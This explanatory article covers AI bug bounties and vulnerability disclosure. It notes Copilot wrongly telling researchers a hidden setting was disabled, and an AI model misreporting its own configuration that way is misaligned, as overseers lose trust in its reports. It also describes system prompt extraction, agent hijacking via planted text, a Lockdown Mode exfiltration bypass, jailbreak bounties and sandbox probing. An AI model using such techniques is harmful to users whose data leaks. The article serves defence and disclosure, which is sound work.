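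The software around the assistant needs ordinary security too. SRLabs, another security firm, reviewed a large organisation's public assistant and found a problem that better refusals would not have fixed. The website's code contained the address of the assistant's server, which was running in debug mode, a developer setting that displays internal details when something goes wrong.

A vendor can also publish whatever doesn't need to be secret. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and Zheng and colleagues describe the openness of Grok 4.1 Fast as a deliberate design choice rather than a vulnerability. A public prompt can't be leaked, and users can check the assistant's account of its rules against the real text. The vendor can then drop the confidentiality rule, which removes any effect the rule has on ordinary replies. This fits OWASP's advice not to treat a system prompt as a secret.

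Publishing instructions might also discourage companies from writing ones they would struggle to defend in public. The Hacker News reported, for example, that WhatsApp had a hidden instruction not to recommend privacy regulators. If WhatsApp had planned to publish it, somebody might have objected beforehand.

Publishing the prompt lets competitors copy it and gives attackers its exact wording. The router maker could release only the rules on tone, scope and refusals, describe the tools in general terms, and keep the staff notes in the staff index.

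The diagnostic mode itself is built into every router the company sells, so someone who examines the update file can still find it after the note is removed from the assistant's reach. Hidden features can also be security flaws themselves. Mondoo, a security company, lists a vulnerability in two router models that may let a remote attacker who can log in to the settings page switch on a hidden debug function. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (August 2026) reported that more than 20 ZBT Link models regularly contacted a server in China and could receive remote instructions. ZBT Link said the feature was for after-sales maintenance.

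The router maker should therefore design the diagnostic mode assuming that everyone knows about it. The mode could require the owner's password as well as a press of the physical button, and keep passwords out of the connection logs. The company could then put the 13 seconds in the manual, and the assistant could answer the customer's question the first time.

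## How vendors should handle flaws found by questioning

Suppose the customer has held the button for 13 seconds, seen the connection logs appear, and now wants to tell the router maker. The established way to report ordinary software flaws is called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor gets time to fix it, often 90 days, and then one or both publish the details. Many companies also run a bug bounty, which pays finders for qualifying reports.

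Coordinated disclosure works well when a report is easy to check. A typical report gives steps that reproduce a fault every time on a particular version of the software. The vendor changes the code, then repeats the steps to confirm the fault is gone. A report that an assistant revealed a hidden setting is often much harder to check, and there may be no faulty code to change.

### Why these reports are hard to process

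According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, product teams need reports they can reproduce, and language models make this difficult because their outputs vary with context. Retuning the model or changing its system prompt can also stop a reported conversation from reproducing the flaw, even if nobody has fixed it.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, announced on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if they work at least 50% of the time. This threshold keeps out lucky one-offs, but it can also keep out real flaws. An attack that works exactly half the time has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten tries. The threshold also excludes an attack that works only 5% of the time, though a persistent attacker may still succeed with it. The announcement sets no threshold for leaks of OpenAI's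 own information, which makes sense because a single successful attempt is enough to expose a secret.

The vendor also has to consider that the model may have invented the setting. Until May 2026, Anthropic's (2026) disclosure rules on HackerOne, a platform that runs disclosure programmes for many companies, required a working demonstration with every report. Anthropic could close false or theoretical reports produced by automated scanners or AI.

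A model's answers can also make a real flaw look harmless. Copilot told the researchers at Varonis that the hidden setting they had uncovered was disabled, but the setting worked when they tried it. Microsoft might have dismissed a serious flaw if it had checked the report by asking Copilot.

Even a correct report may not point to faulty code. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which comes with a useful feature and needs protections around it. The router assistant's search tool is closer to an abuse risk. It found and returned a relevant document, as the company intended, but the company had made a mistake in choosing which documents the tool could search.

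A bounty that Microsoft ran for its workplace Copilot in February and March 2026 excluded flaws that the company could address by changing the documentation alone. If the router maker had the same rule and responded only by adding the diagnostic mode to the manual, the customer would earn nothing.

One flaw can affect many vendors. The staff note leaked because of the router maker's own index, but another leak might come from the model or from search software that hundreds of companies use. Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* directs them to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Finders must therefore work out whom to tell, but they usually see only the replies and can't tell which company's component is at fault. OpenAI reroutes reports between its own safety and security programmes, but that doesn't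 help with a flaw in another company's software.

### What four companies accept and pay for

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish rules on the reports they want, and they revise them often. Anthropic published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in February 2025 and moved its security reports to a public bounty on HackerOne on 7 May 2026. Google (2023) sets out the company's rule on prompts, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the programme it launched in October 2025. Microsoft last revised its Copilot bounty in April 2026, and its current severity ratings for AI systems date from June 2026.

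OpenAI and Anthropic also run selective programmes that pay for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests instead of one. As of August 2026, OpenAI was paying up to $50,000 for one that defeats its biology safeguards, twice the earlier reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 in May 2026 for jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

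| Company | System prompt leak | Jailbreak | Exposure of users' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not named, but leaks of proprietary information are in scope | Only in private programmes | Safety programme if an attacker hijacks an agent; security programme if a user gets past access permissions |
| Anthropic | Not named; the 2025 policy excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses" | By email, public form or the selective programme | Public security bounty |
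| Google | In scope in 2023 only if the prompt held sensitive information | Outside the 2025 bounty, though Google still wants reports | Up to $15,000 for data theft and $20,000 for unauthorised changes to an account |
| Microsoft | Not a vulnerability, and normally unpaid | Normally unpaid; harmful content goes to the security team as "AI derived harm" | Copilot bounty, with payment depending on severity |

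Microsoft has the clearest rule on prompts. It says that extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". It does treat extracting another user's messages as a vulnerability, rated important if the messages are confidential and low if they are not. Microsoft counts such a disclosure only if an attacker could be confident enough that the extracted information is accurate. This condition is sensible for chatbots, because a reply that is equally likely to be invented gives an attacker little to use.

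If the router maker adopted Microsoft's rules, the leaked system prompt would not qualify. The staff note would need a separate assessment because it comes from a document store. A leak of another customer's messages would be more serious than either.

OpenAI's rules go further in protecting the company's own secrets, covering replies that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning even if no user is harmed. Competition may be part of the reason. Someone who obtains a system prompt could reasonably argue that it is proprietary information too, but the announcement doesn't settle this.

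Anthropic sets very different conditions for reports of security flaws and reports of jailbreaks. In its 2025 security policy, the company supports finders' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Participants in the jailbreak programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has resolved it. It makes sense to be careful with a method for extracting information about biological weapons, especially if it works on other companies' models. But those companies can't protect against a method they don't know about, so the agreement would be better if it explicitly allowed participants to report jailbreaks to them privately.

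An undocumented setting found by questioning may fit neither reporting route, because it is not a universal jailbreak and may not look like a conventional security flaw. The finder can help by describing what somebody could do with the setting, as well as how the assistant came to disclose it. Good evidence can also raise the payment. For a critical information disclosure in Copilot, Microsoft pays $12,000 for a high-quality report and $4,000 for a low-quality one.

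### Which boundary the finder crossed

Companies and researchers sometimes disagree about whether a disclosure is a flaw. In 2024 Marco Figueroa, who manages generative AI bug bounties at Mozilla, was using ChatGPT to improve some code when an odd error message suggested that there was a file system behind the chat. Figueroa got ChatGPT to list the files in its sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can run code, and found that users could also upload, move and run files there. According to Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, Figueroa called this a design flaw and argued that the details could one day help an attacker escape the sandbox. OpenAI replied that none of it was a vulnerability or unexpected behaviour, and that the research contained technical inaccuracies.

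OpenAI has the stronger argument about the file listing. Figueroa stayed inside the sandbox and did not reach other users' data or OpenAI's wider systems. Information about the sandbox might help someone look for a way out, but a vendor can't treat every such detail as a flaw.

The argument is weaker for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people build for others to use. Users could extract the instructions and files that the builders had added. Figueroa said that some builders had included their organisation's private data without realising this. OpenAI pointed to its documentation, which tells builders to leave out anything they don't want users to know, and to a warning on the screen where they upload files. Private data could still reach strangers despite this guidance. A vendor in this position can decide that the reported behaviour is not a vulnerability and still conclude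 that too many builders have missed the warning.

The Copilot flaw that Varonis found by questioning did cross a boundary, because an attacker could use the hidden setting to reach a victim's connected services, such as email. Knowing the setting's name would not have harmed anyone by itself. In an advisory on 18 August 2026, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and gave it 8.8 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale. The fix needed no action from users.

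The advisory credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft with finding the flaw. It doesn't explain how each contributed, but the separate credits suggest that more than one person may have found it independently. If so, an attacker could have found it too. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, so the fix took about eight months. Neither company knew of any attacks during that time, but that is a long wait for a flaw that needs only one click from the victim.

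A third case shows why vendors should not judge how serious a report is by how the flaw was found. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits connections to outside services. The setting is meant to make it harder for malicious instructions in a document or web page to send a user's data to an attacker. The security company Check Point found a way around it through ChatGPT's web page previews. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and the details came out in November.

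Check Point examined the application and did not need ChatGPT to reveal a secret. The flaw was serious because it could send chat data to an attacker's server, and in the desktop app this did not even require a click. Training the model to refuse more questions would not have fixed the flaw in the preview. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the fix on its servers.

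A week before Check Point's announcement, another company, Parameter Labs, had described a flaw that let an attacker take over an account through the same preview feature. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different. Companies often pay only for the first report of a flaw, so treating the second report as a duplicate could have cost its finder a reward and left one of the flaws unfixed. When two reports look similar, vendors should compare the causes of the flaws, not just the features they affect.

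### Safe harbours

A researcher who wants to report a flaw may worry about being sued or losing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, argues that this worry discourages useful research, because rules against misuse also apply to people testing whether misuse is possible. It proposes that AI companies offer a legal safe harbour, which protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects them from losing their accounts.

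In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and report flaws in good faith under its rules, though it alone decides who qualifies. The promise doesn't mention account suspensions. It may not protect someone who questions Claude about hidden settings, because the policy excludes adversarial testing of models.

HackerOne lists a safe harbour for AI research separately from its general one. On 7 May 2026, the day Anthropic's old disclosure programme was closing, the programme's listing included the general protection, but the field for the AI protection was empty. This does not mean Anthropic had refused the AI protection, but a researcher could not have relied on having it.

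Someone caught collecting customers' data could claim to be a researcher, and a promise never to suspend researchers' accounts would make it harder to stop an attack in progress. Vendors can avoid most of these problems by setting conditions on researchers' conduct. Anthropic requires researchers to leave other people's accounts alone, do no more than is needed to prove the flaw, keep no data they come across, and make no threats or demands for payment. An attacker who copies a customer database breaks these conditions, even if they claim to be a researcher.

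Telling researchers and attackers apart during a test is harder. Microsoft asks researchers to include a particular label in their account names where possible, and Anthropic's HackerOne rules asked them to use an email address from the platform. An attacker could copy the label, so it shouldn't protect an account from every block, but it gives the vendor a reason to message the user before closing the account permanently.

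The router maker could offer a simple version of this by allowing customers to question the assistant and test routers they own, provided they report what they find and stop if they see someone else's data. The company should also state that its promise doesn't bind others, such as the model's supplier.

### Too many reports, and too little in them

The number of reports is also a concern. Google received more than 140 in the first year of its AI bounty, and about one in six led to a change. If checking a report takes two hours, a company with the same success rate spends 12 hours checking reports for each useful one it finds. If AI-written reports then increase the total tenfold without revealing any more real flaws, that rises to 120 hours. A small router maker might stop reading the reports.

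A standard form would help, because staff could quickly see which reports lack evidence. Longpre and colleagues proposed this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), along with broader disclosure programmes and a shared system for passing reports to all the companies affected. For a setting found by questioning, the form should ask for:

- the product, the date and a conversation ID, if there is one, so that the vendor can find the original exchange. Microsoft asks for this ID in Copilot reports;
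- the number of attempts, including failures, and whether the questions already contained the answer;
- what happened when the finder tried the setting, or why it was unsafe to try;
- who could come to harm, and which other products the finder has tested.

The vendor's reporting form should not require the finder to identify the model or the faulty component, since the vendor can look those up much more easily. The vendor should also accept a report without a working demonstration if testing the claim would mean accessing someone else's account or router.

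The shared system is harder to design well. It would spare finders from writing to every vendor, but it could also reveal a working attack to many people before all the products are safe. A coordinator could reduce that risk by first sending each company a short description of the affected component and the possible harm, then sending the full details only to companies that use the component.

### When EU law requires a report

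The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products that were already on the market. Most of its other requirements, including one to have a coordinated disclosure policy, apply from December 2027.

A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability in its product if it learns that attackers are actively exploiting it. The first warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer also has to inform affected users.

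Good-faith testing is not an attack, so a researcher's report doesn't start the 24-hour deadline by itself. The deadline starts if the router maker then finds signs that criminals have used the same flaw.

The Act clearly covers the router and its internal software. It probably doesn't cover a support assistant on the company's website, since the router works without it. An assistant built into the router's app could be covered, because the Act includes remote services that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs for one of its functions. The router maker should look at where the flaw is, because the Act covers a flaw in the router even if the customer learned about it from the website's assistant.

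If the assistant discloses customers' personal data, EU data protection law also generally requires the company to notify a regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This applies even if no attacker was involved.

### A procedure for the router maker

The router maker can handle these reports in six steps. It should first acknowledge each report. Anthropic, for example, promises to do so within three business days.

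1. **Reproduce the disclosure.** Staff repeat the finder's questions in fresh sessions and record how often the setting comes out. If the assistant reveals it 5% of the time, they need 59 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
2. **Check the real configuration.** The customer had to rely on controls and repeated questions, but the company has the ground truth. Staff search the system prompt, the document index and the router's code for the setting, then test it on a spare router. They should do this even if the first step fails.
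3. **Identify the boundary.** Staff work out what a person could reach with the setting that they should not be able to reach, and whether it belongs to the company, the person asking or somebody else.
4. **Fix the exposure as well as the wording.** A new refusal may stop one conversation from working. The company also has to remove the information from the assistant's reach and repair anything that was safe only while it stayed secret.
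5. **Tell the people affected.** They may include customers, suppliers, regulators and other companies with the same component.
6. **Credit the finder.** The company explains what it decided and, if the finder agrees, names them in any public notice.

The steps can overlap. If a report describes a way into other people's routers, the company should remove the relevant document from the index immediately and count sessions afterwards, using a private copy of the assistant.

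If a reported setting turns out not to exist, the router maker should still tell the finder that it checked the configuration and found nothing. It may also need to fix the assistant, since a customer who follows invented instructions could erase the router's settings.

### The harmless setting

Suppose the report is about the original diagnostic mode. The customer writes that the assistant mentioned it in seven out of ten fresh sessions, always gave the figure as 13 seconds, and that the logs appeared on their own router. Staff get the same answer in 12 of 20 sessions. They find the staff note in the index, and the number matches the router's code.

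The company then checks what the mode allows. It requires someone to press a physical button, and the company confirms that the logs contain no passwords and that the extra settings don't open the router to the internet. The customer has read a note meant for staff but gained access only to information about their own router. Leaking the note is a mistake, though the setting is harmless.

The company removes the staff folder from customers' searches, checks it for anything more sensitive, and then documents the mode in the manual. Telling the assistant not to mention 13 seconds would be a poor response, since the rest of the folder would stay in the index. The developer of the model has nothing to fix, because the search tool returned a document that the model should never have received.

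No customer needs an urgent warning, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties don't apply because nobody is exploiting a vulnerability. The company thanks the customer and offers to name them in the release notes. It might not pay them for finding the setting, but a small reward for reporting the exposed folder would be fair, because the folder could have held something much worse.

### The setting that opens remote access

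Now suppose the assistant describes a different feature, which lets support staff log in to a router over the internet. The finder gets this answer in only one of 50 sessions, and it includes a password that, according to the assistant, works on every router of that model. The finder sensibly doesn't try the password on anyone else's router.

If 500 customers a month ask about remote access, a 2% leak rate means about ten of them could receive the password, and any of them could publish it. The company therefore removes the note immediately, before it has finished checking the report.

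Staff find the password in the note, next to a comment that a software update switched the feature off last year. Varonis found with Copilot that a setting described as disabled may still work, so the staff test a fully updated router from outside their network, and the password lets them in. An attacker could get into a stranger's router the same way, change its settings and perhaps redirect the household's traffic. Under Microsoft's standards for harm to others, this would be a serious vulnerability no matter how rarely the assistant mentions the password.

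Removing the note doesn't make the password secret again, so the company has to release an update that either turns the feature off or gives each router its own password and requires the owner's permission. It should also look for unexpected remote logins, and search the assistant's past conversations for the password to find out when the leak began and how many people saw it.

If the logs show that an attacker has used the password, the 24-hour deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act starts when the company becomes aware of that use. Even if the logs show no such use, the company should contact the firm that made the router's software and any other brands that sell the same hardware, since the password may work on their products too.

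Customers have to act in this case, because many routers don't update themselves. The company should agree on a publication date with the finder, release the update first, and then tell owners how to install it or switch off remote access. If it finds attacks before the update is ready, it should warn owners immediately and tell them how to protect themselves, without publishing the password. The public notice should credit the finder and explain that the flaw was found through the support assistant, so that other companies know to check which documents their assistants can search.
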